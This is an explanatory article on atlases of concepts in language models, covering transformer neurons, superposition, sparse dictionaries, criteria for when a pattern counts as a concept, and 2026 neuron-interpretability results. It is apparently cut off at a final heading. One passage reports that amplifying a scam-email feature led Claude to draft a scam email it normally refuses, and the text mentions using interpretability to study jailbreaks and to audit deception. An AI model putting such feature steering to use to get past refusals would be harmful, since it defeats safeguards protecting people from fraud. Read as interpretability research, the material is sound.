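# What an atlas of neural concepts in language models should catalogue

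## What a concept atlas is and which parts of a language model it can list

An atlas of neural concepts is a catalogue of what a neural network has learned to represent. Each entry pairs a part of the network that researchers can locate and measure with a short description of what that part stands for, such as "medicine" or "the next word is plural". Here, the networks are large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until it predicts text well, but leaves them without descriptions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, try to supply those descriptions and collect them in atlases.

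A much-discussed entry comes from the map of Claude 3.0 Sonnet that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published in 2024. The unit is a pattern of activity across many neurons in the model's middle layer, and its label is "Golden Gate Bridge". The example texts that activate it mention the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Vietnamese and Russian, and the unit also responds to a picture of the bridge. The entry is linked to others according to how much their patterns involve the same neurons. Nearby entries include Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's *Vertigo*. The entry also has evidence from an intervention. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it had none, but when the researchers amplified the unit, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

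Example texts show when a unit is active, but its activity may only correlate with something else the model represents. An intervention shows that changing the unit changes what the model writes.

Labels are also distinct from units, since one unit can have several. On Neuronpedia, an open-source website for looking up the internals of language models, an entry for a unit in Google's Gemma-2-27B has two labels generated by different models. One is "Tornado framework, breaking news, inventions". The other describes source-code syntax, such as import statements and script tags. Tornado is a Python web framework, so both labels may partly describe the same thing, but a reader who saw only the first would form quite a different idea of the unit from a reader who saw only the second.

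### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models that researchers often study, the list has 4,096 numbers. As the text passes through the model's layers, each layer reads the vector at each position and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

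h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention part of that layer has added its contribution. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Researchers can therefore ask what one component contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next word.

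Attention heads move information between positions. Each head compares the current position with earlier ones, weights them, and copies the resulting mixture of their information to the current position. Two heads together can continue a repeated sequence. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" occurred earlier in a text, they raise the score of "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again.

The MLP part of a layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position by itself and consists of thousands of neurons. In the classic design, neuron i computes one number and multiplies a fixed vector by it:

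aᵢ = σ(vᵢ · h + bᵢ), contribution to the stream = aᵢ wᵢ

Here vᵢ and bᵢ determine what the neuron responds to, σ is a simple nonlinear function, aᵢ is the neuron's activation and wᵢ is its output vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as adding a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by an activation that depends on the context.

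Llama 3 and many other recent models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two readings of the stream. Only one of the readings passes through the nonlinear function, so the product can be strongly negative, and then the neuron adds a multiple of −wᵢ. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that negative activations of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct push the model towards the word "John", both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Because a neuron's positive and negative activations can have different effects, some researchers count each sign as a separate unit, called a neuron pole.

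The vectors vᵢ and wᵢ are weights, which stay the same for every text once training ends, while the activation aᵢ changes from token to token. Most atlases describe activations, but an atlas can also catalogue weights. One advantage is that a model has a finite number of weights, so an atlas can list them all, whereas no one can run every possible text through the model to record its activations.

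Researchers test what a unit does by interfering with it. In an ablation, they switch it off, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and compare the output with the normal one. In steering, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, they add a vector to the residual stream or raise a unit's activation, and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

Neurons are an obvious thing to list inside an MLP because the activation function σ acts on each of them separately. For this reason, Barez and colleagues call the MLP's coordinate system a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis. One could rotate all 4,096 of its coordinates, and rotate the weights that read and write them to match, without changing what the model computes. There is therefore no special reason to expect the 17th coordinate to mean anything, and a concept may lie along any direction. Barez and colleagues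 also define a circuit, which is larger than a neuron or a direction, as a set of components or units, and the connections that carry information between them, that jointly produce some behaviour.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so an atlas of concepts cannot simply be a numbered list of neurons with one label each. The most famous example, which Cammarata recalls from early work on image models in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of polysemantic, under which the neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts and interventions on it must affect behaviour connected with both.

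Whether a neuron meets such a definition can depend on whether one examines the texts that activate it or its effect on the output. The "John" neuron activates on texts about password cracking and the Gospels, which have little in common, but it promotes the same word each time. The automatic description that Shone and Dunlap looked up was based on the activating texts and does not mention "John".

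The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly perpendicular. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three concepts as arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two of these arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5. When only the first concept is present, at strength 1, a reading along its own arrow gives 1, and readings along the other two give −0.5 each. A threshold that turns negative numbers into zero removes both false readings.

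This works only if the concepts rarely occur together. When two are present, each reads as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and each concept reads as 0.

Random directions interfere far less in high-dimensional spaces. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions overlap by zero on average, with a typical deviation of 1/√d, which for 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016. At most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but if we draw 65,536 at random, we should expect fewer than one of the roughly two billion pairs to overlap by more than 0.1. The interference adds up when many concepts are present at once. With 80 concepts, each at strength 1, the noise on any single reading is around √80/64, or 0.14, against a signal of 1. That is tolerable as long as only a small fraction of the stored concepts is in use on any one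 token.

If a model does this, it has more concepts than neurons, so the concepts' directions cannot all line up with neuron axes, and individual neurons take part in several concepts. The geometry shows that superposition is possible, but not how much language models use it. Barez and colleagues class superposition as a hypothesis. They note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every concept, and that the methods that look for hidden directions can return interpretable ones where there is no superposition. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons in the early image models and attributes them to the models' architecture and the weak tools of the time. On this account, a network with too little capacity makes its concepts coarser, using one neuron for many kinds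 of car rather than one for both cars and cats.

### What today's atlases list

Atlases have changed as this dispute developed. Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference work for the neurons of GPT2-Small, an early OpenAI model. That October, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) called the neuron the most natural computational unit of a network but not a natural unit for human understanding, and the field largely switched to directions. Researchers usually find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary, called a dictionary feature, becomes an entry in the atlas.

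The Claude 3.0 Sonnet map was the first of this kind for a large commercial model. It covered cities, people, chemical elements and scientific fields, as well as more abstract concepts such as bugs in code, gender bias and keeping secrets. One feature was active on scam emails. Claude normally refuses to write these, but it drafted one when the researchers activated the feature strongly enough. Anthropic estimated that the map's millions of features were a small subset of the concepts in the model, and that finding the full set with the same technique would take far more computing power than training the model had taken.

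In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a suite of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. It includes sparse autoencoders for every layer of these models, up to the one with 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input and so describe a computation as well as a state. In its *Gemma Scope* documentation, Google compares the suite to a microscope and suggests using it to study jailbreaks and hallucinations.

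Neuronpedia hosts these dictionaries and much else, and is now closer to a collection of atlases than a single one. Its search covers 50 million units. Some of these units are probes, detectors that researchers train on labelled examples of a concept. The site also offers lenses, which translate an activation into words the model is disposed to say, and graphs that trace how active units influence one another on a single prompt. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, June 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. A typical entry for a feature shows the texts that activate it most, the words it promotes and how often it is active.

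Researchers never entirely stopped cataloguing neurons, and in 2026 they catalogued many more. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had already released a database describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with descriptions written by a model they had trained for the purpose. In November 2026, Neuronpedia added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. The same month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, presented Goodfire's neuron atlas, which is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They describe a neuron primarily by its role in the surrounding circuits, and only secondarily by what the texts that activate it have in common. Another database, Neuron Lens, covers every neuron and attention head in two open models.

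Qwen3-8B, also from Alibaba, has atlases of both sorts. Neuronpedia has a dictionary of about 65,000 directions for the residual stream after one layer. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* covers all 442,368 MLP neurons, 12,288 in each of 36 layers. Its makers pushed every neuron in both directions, asked the model "Who are you?" each time, and had another language model classify the answers. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, Qwen3-8B said it was someone or something other than an AI. An entry from each shows how little the two have in common:

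| | Neuronpedia | Neuron Persona Library |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Direction 8 in a learned dictionary | Neuron 271 |
| Location | Residual stream after layer 18 | MLP of layer 7 |
| Description | "ancient peoples and places" | "I am a smallpox virus" |
| Basis for the description | Texts that activate the unit and words it promotes | The model's reply when the neuron is pushed up |
| Further evidence | Active on 0.011% of tokens; promotes "Arabic", "Catalonia" and "-era" | Strength of the push; ratings for weirdness and coherence |

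The neurons' ordinary contributions may be quite different from what their descriptions suggest, because each description records the model's reply to a single prompt under a very large push. The push is the neuron's output vector, scaled to between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream. Neuron Persona Library also reports that under strong pushes about a third of the replies change when only the batching of the computation changes, although 536 of 580 clear personas came out the same in three reruns.

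The two atlases describe the same network but have no entry in common, and better descriptions would not change that. A neuron's output vector and a dictionary direction are both lists of 4,096 numbers, so one can measure how similar they are, but they remain separate entries. Anyone who builds an atlas must therefore choose whether to list neurons, directions, circuits, pieces of the weights or functional roles, and decide what a pattern in any of them has to do before it counts as a concept.

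## When an internal pattern counts as a concept

Researchers credit a model with a concept of medicine on quite different grounds. One team finds a unit that is active on medical texts, while another adds a vector to the activations and watches the model start to talk about symptoms. A pattern can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Five criteria lie behind such claims, here with "medicine" as the example:

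| Criterion | What has to be true for the pattern to count as "medicine" |
|---|---|
| Selectivity | When the pattern is strongly active, the text is almost always medical: P(medical, given activation above a threshold) is close to 1 |
| Decodability | A simple rule applied to the pattern, usually a weighted sum with a cut-off, separates new medical texts from other texts with an error below some small ε |
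| Control | Setting the pattern to another value changes the model's behaviour on medical matters in the expected direction, and changes little else |
| Inference | The pattern combines with patterns for other concepts, and the model reaches conclusions that follow from them together |
| Naming | A person can describe the pattern briefly, and someone else can predict from the description when it will be active or what it will do |

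### How the criteria come apart

A unit that is active on 2% of medical texts and on nothing else is perfectly selective for medicine. But if we used it to classify a set of texts, half of them medical, we would get only 51% right, because it is inactive on nearly all the medical ones. A concept can also be decodable when no single neuron is selective for it. Suppose one neuron is active on texts about medicine or cars, and another on texts about medicine or cooking. Neither is selective for medicine, but a rule that requires both to be active finds the medical texts, along with the occasional text about both cars and cooking.

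Selectivity also depends on which texts are compared. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a unit that separates honest from dishonest statements. If the honest examples are also the formal ones, "formality" fits the unit just as well as "honesty". They conclude that a label belongs to a unit together with a contrast set, the examples used to tell the concept from its absence.

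An internal pattern can control a model's behavior without responding selectively to the matching concept. The neuron that makes Qwen3-8B claim to be a smallpox virus when pushed very hard may have nothing to do with smallpox on ordinary text. Similarly, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a vector that reliably makes a model more polite may mix several concepts or work by a route that the model does not normally use.

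Showing that a model uses a pattern in inference takes more than showing that the pattern controls its output. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas should answer Austin. If a pattern in the model stands for Texas, replacing it with the pattern for California should change the answer to Sacramento. A vector that only promoted the word "California" would make the model answer "California" instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small sets of neurons that carry the step from city to state in such questions, and changed the model's answer by steering them. A stricter test would also check whether the model's answers about the state's governor and largest city change, since a concept of Texas should support many conclusions.

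A pattern that takes part in an inference must have effects, but it can still fail a test of control such as ablation, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

Even a good label is little evidence that the model uses the pattern it describes. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which automatically written labels scored well on random structure. Some random patterns evidently match describable properties of text closely enough for a label to predict their activity, although training has not given them a function.

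### A probe that reads something the model does not use

An example with invented numbers illustrates the gap between decodability and control. A researcher trains a linear probe to recognise medical passages from a model's residual stream, then tests it on 2,000 new passages, half of them medical. The probe projects each activation vector h onto a unit vector p and labels the passage medical if p · h is positive. The projections average +1.645 for medical passages and −1.645 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the projections in each group follow a normal distribution, 95% of each group falls on the correct side of zero, so the probe classifies about 1,900 passages correctly.

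The researcher now removes the direction:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

Every passage then has a projection of exactly zero, so the probe performs no better than chance. Yet the model still answers 780 of 1,000 medical exam questions correctly, and its next-word predictions are unchanged.

One explanation is that no later part of the model reads the direction. A later neuron with input weights vᵢ now receives

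vᵢ · h′ = vᵢ · h − (p · h)(vᵢ · p)

If vᵢ is perpendicular to p, the last term is zero and the neuron receives the same number as before. Removing p cannot change the model's output if all the later neurons and attention heads, and the final step that converts the stream into a score for each token, read only directions perpendicular to p (again leaving out the rescaling step).

But the model might instead have stored the topic along a second direction and read it from there. To check, the researcher can train a new probe on h′. If the new probe also reaches 95%, the ablation removed only one copy of the information. If it does no better than chance, no copy remains that a linear probe can find at that point in the model, which makes it much more likely that the model did not need the information for these tasks. The result also depends on the choice of tasks, since a model might use "medical"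 to decide whether to recommend seeing a doctor, and exam questions would not reveal that.

The 95% figure needs checking, because a probe can score well by memorising which words tend to occur in medical passages. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train a probe to predict it. If such a probe reached 90% where guessing would give 50%, memorisation could explain most of the original result.

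Real models show a similar gap. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties that a probe could read from a model's activations. How easily a probe could extract a property did not correlate with how much the model's task performance depended on it.

*Readout Representation* (2025) defines a representation by what one can recover from it, whatever caused it. By that definition, the model in the example represents medicine along p. The definition has the advantage of covering dreams, in which brain activity has content although the thing it is about is absent. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several disciplines use the word "representation", gives a reason to think the model does not represent medicine along p. Information that is not available to any other part of a system plays no role in producing or explaining the system's behaviour.

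Philosophers who treat concepts as abilities would also not equate the concept with the direction. To them, having a concept of medicine means being able to do such things as tell medical questions from others and answer them sensibly. These abilities belong to the whole model. It kept the ones the researcher tested even after it lost p, so those abilities do not depend on p, at least while any backup is intact.

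The stricter answer is better for an atlas whose readers want to explain or change a model. A team that only wants to flag medical conversations could still use the probe, so the entry is worth including if it is marked as decodable rather than as used by the model.

Another reason to require that the model use a pattern is that this allows the pattern to be wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three requirements from Harding: an activation must carry information about a property, the model must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. In the example, the probe misclassifies about 100 passages. One of them might describe a mechanic diagnosing an engine. If the model then recommends seeing a doctor, and stops doing so when the pattern is removed, the pattern has misrepresented the passage.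 If the model instead discusses spark plugs, only the probe was wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) similarly argues that when a network treats two different inputs as the same, saying that it misrepresents them can help explain why it gives the wrong answer.

### What a "feature" is, and what the evidence for one supports

Papers on these questions usually use the term "feature", which has several meanings. Joshi and colleagues list four within mechanistic interpretability: an individual neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a learned dictionary and a node in a circuit. All four are internal parts of a model on which researchers can intervene. Researchers in the neighbouring field of causal representation learning instead try to recover the hidden factors that produced the data, such as the topic and sentiment of a text. An atlas of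 those factors would describe the world that the model learned from rather than the model itself, and its entries need not match those in an atlas of the model's internal parts.

In their own analysis, Joshi and colleagues call any subspace (a direction or the space that several directions span) a feature, and leave it to further evidence whether it means anything. Barez and colleagues make that evidence part of the definition. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is both "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of a concept, which combines decodability with control. The direction p from the invented example is a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition, but it would not be one under Barez and colleagues' definition unless some other task showed that it has an effect.

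Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, to match claims with evidence. For example, if the activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, they may say that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. A counterfactual question is about a particular run, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse when a jailbreak succeeded. To answer it, researchers need a causal model that specifies what else would have stayed the same, which an ordinary intervention experiment does not supply.

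Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Language models graded the claims and the methods behind them, and the researchers checked a sample. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. A typical example is a paper that trains a probe and then reports that the model "encodes" the property. The figure partly reflects loose vocabulary, since many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a property can be decoded. It fell to 47% when Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that rested only on conventional verbs or on the word "the".

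The problem is worse in an atlas, where a label such as "medicine" often has no verb to show whether the makers observed a correlation or changed the model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues hold that only counterfactual evidence can establish what a unit means, and they admit that such evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. For an atlas with millions of entries, a more realistic standard is to state whether anyone has intervened on each one and what happened.

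### One concept, two or none

The criteria so far test whether a pattern carries a given concept, but with real neurons it is often unclear what the concept is. Psychologists faced the same difficulty in studying people's concepts. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity alone cannot explain why things fall under a single concept, because it is too easy to find. A plum and a lawnmower have endless properties in common, such as weighing less than ten tonnes, so something else must determine which properties matter. Murphy and Medin proposed that people's theories about the world do this by explaining why the members of a category belong together. Tigges and colleagues cite their paper in support of describing neurons by what they compute, since texts that look unrelated may share a regularity that one notices only after understanding the computation.

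The "John" neuron responds when the next word is "John", whether the question is about the password cracker John the Ripper or the Gospel author. If we compared only the password questions with recipes, we might label the neuron "password cracking". With only the Gospel questions, we might label it "Christianity".

The neuron's output is another reason to count a single concept. If its activation is −3 in both contexts, it adds −3w to the residual stream each time, where w is its output vector. Information about which John is meant must therefore come from the rest of the stream. Shone and Dunlap count concepts by what a neuron writes, and in their samples neurons wrote two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Counting the subjects of the activating texts would give many more concepts.

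The neuron could count as carrying one concept or two under the definitions in the survey by Barez and colleagues. They define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognise in different contexts, and they treat the two meanings of "bank" as different concepts. By the same reasoning, the apostle and the password cracker are two concepts, and the neuron would meet their definition of a polysemantic neuron if switching it off made "John" less likely in both contexts. But the name "John" is also a reusable unit of information, and if the name is the concept, the neuron carries only one.

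There is also a case that the John neuron represents no concept. Philosophers such as Robert Brandom hold that having a concept means knowing what follows from applying it. In Brandom's example, a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things has no concept of red, because it can draw no conclusions from its squawk. The John neuron sits near the end of the model's 32 layers and makes the model more likely to output a name. That alone does not help the model conclude anything about the apostle or the software.

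The best entry for this neuron is "the next word is John", which is a concept about a word and not about either John. Two prompts are weak evidence even for that. A better test would be to run the model on a large collection of texts and count how often "John" actually comes next when the neuron is strongly active.

The neuron that Cammarata describes is harder to judge. It first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. Each stage resembles the one before, since "diy" contains "iy" and "do it yourself" means the same as "diy", but "do it yourself" neither contains "iy" nor shares a meaning with it.

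The neuron's history explains how these things came to share a neuron, but it does not make them one concept. When the trained model reads a text, later layers receive only the neuron's activation multiplied by its output vector. So if the neuron still responds to "iy", we should look at what it does in a word like "Riyadh". If it pushes the model towards tools and home repairs there too, it carries one concept, DIY, and its response to "Riyadh" is a false positive. If it instead helps the model spell "Riyadh", and helps it predict talk of shelves and paint after "do it yourself", it carries two concepts, and later layers must use the same output vector differently depending on the rest of the residual stream. If ablating the neuron made no difference in either context, even with possible backups removed, it would carry no concept by the control criterion.

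Until someone runs these tests, two is the better guess. The strings "diy" and "do it yourself" belong together because one abbreviates the other, whereas "iy" is just a fragment of spelling.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single job depends on what counts as "one thing", for example whether closely related idioms in two languages are lumped together. It also depends on how far one looks into weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks that little in interpretability depends on the exact count, and that why things share a neuron matters more. How one counts matters more for an atlas, because a reader who searches for "steam engine" will find the *Titanic* neuron only if the atlas's makers included its weak activations.

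### Patterns without names

Barez and colleagues do not require a concept to have a human name. A model may have learned a coherent, reusable unit of information for which people have no word. But they use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts, so an atlas of features in that sense would exclude such units.

Some patterns seem nameless only because people have looked for the wrong thing. An automated tool listed several "unrelated jobs" for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text. According to Cammarata, the neuron often detected that the next word would be "boat". In other cases, the person reading the examples may lack the concept. Commenters on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mention entropy, which people derive to model the world better rather than observe directly. Someone who had never learned about entropy might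 call a neuron polysemantic if it responded to both melting ice and shuffled cards.

People can sometimes learn such concepts from a machine. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and used them to improve grandmasters' play. A rule that admitted only patterns with existing names would have excluded these concepts.

An atlas needs a way to exclude random directions, almost all of which are nameless. Requiring each pattern to have a name is a poor filter, however, because automatic labels can score well on random structure. Other tests do not need a name. For example, researchers could show people 50 texts on which a pattern is active and 50 on which it is not, then ask them to sort new ones. If people do better than chance, they have learned a distinction that they may be unable to put into words. If they fail, a classifier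 trained on the same task might still succeed. Researchers could then ablate the pattern and check that this worsens the model's predictions more than removing random directions of similar strength does.

Patterns that pass both tests belong in the atlas, with a number, example texts, measured effects and a blank label. Readers could not search for them by word, so they would have to find them through similar entries or through the behaviour they affect. Including them is still worthwhile for safety work. Joshi and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers overlook structure that affects a model's behaviour because it does not fit human categories. An auditor who searches for "deception" and finds nothing should still be able to see which unnamed units were active when the model gave a false answer.

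## The case for cataloguing individual neurons

The simplest atlas of a language model lists its neurons. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so the makers of the atlas do not have to decide where one ends and the next begins, or train a second network to find them. A learned dictionary only approximates the model's activations, and whatever it fails to reconstruct goes into an error term that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for preferring neurons.

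Neurons also have fixed addresses. "Layer 28, neuron 2760" refers to the same weights in every copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so two teams can test the same entry by sharing only its address. *Neuron Persona Library* lets readers look up any neuron in Qwen3-8B by layer and number. The address stays valid after finetuning, the further training that adapts a model to a new purpose, because finetuning changes the weights but not the neurons' positions. Shone and Dunlap relied on this when they compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. With a dictionary, they would first have had to check whether the old directions still fitted the new model.

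A neuron's number is arbitrary, because shuffling the neurons in a layer, together with their weights, would not change what the model computes. Neuron 2760 in one model therefore has no special relation to neuron 2760 in a separately trained model.

### The structure of a SwiGLU neuron

Llama 3, Qwen3 and many other current models use a gated design known as SwiGLU. Each neuron has three weight vectors. The gate vector gᵢ and the input vector uᵢ each take a reading of the residual stream h, and the output vector wᵢ is what the neuron adds to the stream:

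aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · h) × (uᵢ · h), contribution to the stream = aᵢ wᵢ

where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)). This function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The gate reading therefore determines how far the neuron is open, and once it is open, the input reading determines the sign of the activation.

Suppose the gate reading is 4, which SiLU turns into 3.93. If the input reading is 2, the activation is 7.86 and the neuron adds 7.86wᵢ to the stream. If the input reading is −2, the neuron adds −7.86wᵢ, which pushes the model the opposite way. With a gate reading of −4, the neuron is practically closed, because SiLU gives only −0.07 and the same two input readings produce activations of about −0.14 and 0.14.

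A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and these two signs are its poles. Some neurons operate mainly at one pole. For example, the "John" neuron's gate is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so Shone and Dunlap describe the neuron as adding −w. Other neurons operate at both poles, so a single label would have to cover two functions. Arora and colleagues include the sign in a neuron's address, as in L23/N8079−, the negative pole of neuron 8079 in layer 23.

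Training determines which pole is positive, but the choice is arbitrary. If we negated both uᵢ and wᵢ, every activation aᵢ would change sign, but the product aᵢwᵢ and the model's behavior would stay the same.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars was evidence that a list of neurons would make a poor list of concepts. A circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in an image model in 2019 seemed to explain why. A car detector appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and they concluded that the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This became the standard example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure this explanation requires.

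For language models, the discouraging evidence came from two sets of scores in 2023. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to describe each neuron of an older model, then to predict from the description alone how active the neuron would be on each token of further text. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored neurons in a one-layer transformer from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

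Neither score settles whether neurons in current models are interpretable. A one-layer model with 512 neurons has little room for specialisation and no later neurons in which to trace a neuron's effects. In the OpenAI test, a neuron could fail because GPT-4 had described it badly. Architecture can also matter a lot, as Cammarata found with InceptionV1, the image model on which much early interpretability research relied. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were after Cammarata retrained it on the same data and at the same size with later architectural improvements. Those improvements were meant to help deep layers learn, and the gain in interpretability was a by-product. This result weakens the old evidence from image models, but language models have to be tested separately.

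### What the 2026 estimates measure

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in models of up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

The estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts, as the *Titanic* neuron showed. Cammarata prefers to judge an activation by its size relative to the neuron's strongest ones, whereas most researchers use percentiles, and the two methods can give different cutoffs. When he counted only strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. He treats the numbers as a rough guide to what kind of system a network is, and warns against optimising them.

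Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. A neuron whose positive pole promotes one word and whose negative pole promotes an unrelated one counts as two poles with one job each. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often two of them belong to the same neuron. An atlas can deal with this by giving each pole its own entry, which doubles the number of entries but requires no new method.

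Tigges and colleagues supply the measurements that Cammarata's essay mostly lacks. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that activates a few of them for each token. One additional expert, the shared expert, is always active.

In one ablation test, researchers kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the expert activations, leaving 320 out of 4,096 in each layer, and raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the loss started at 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

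The ablation removes a different set of neurons on every token, so a neuron that is idle on one sentence may be essential to the next, and the result does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. The test supports the conclusion that neurons contribute most when they are strongly active, which Tigges and colleagues locate above the 97th percentile of a neuron's activations and below the 3rd. This makes an atlas easier to write, because a label that covers only those extremes can leave out the many weaker responses without missing much of what the neuron contributes.

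Tigges and colleagues next tested how many roles a neuron has. For different texts that strongly activate a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped these small circuits into modes, placing two texts in the same mode if the neuron plays a similar part in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One example is a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. The number of modes depends on how similar two circuits must be to be grouped together, and a finer grouping would produce more. Tigges and colleagues also state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

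Finally, they tested descriptions written by AI agents that ran experiments on each neuron. A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the non-firing passages were random text. This is a fairly easy test, because a judge given the label "sport" could tell most tennis passages from random text even if the neuron responded only to tennis. A judge with the same accuracy could also pick out mostly wrong passages from a large collection if the neuron rarely fires. For example, if a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge errs on 5% of both firing and non-firing passages, the neuron will fire on only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out.

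In a more demanding test, the researchers ablated the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, then filled in simulated activations that a model had guessed, token by token, from the description. In the high-activation range, the simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. To take invented numbers, if ablation raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible substitute could undo 8 of them, the simulated activations would undo about 5.8. This result is stronger evidence than the detection score, because the description had to predict when and how strongly the neuron would fire, and errors were weighted by how much they affected the model's predictions. The agents could also use a description to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to explain if the descriptions had only captured accidental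 features of the example texts.

The evidence also depends on which texts the tests used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what happens on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, and sequences whose rule the model has to infer from the prompt. People often want a model's behaviour explained because it is unusual, and a label that is accurate on ordinary text may fail on such inputs. The neuron's address and output vector would still be correct, but the description of when it fires would need new tests.

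### Neurons in circuits

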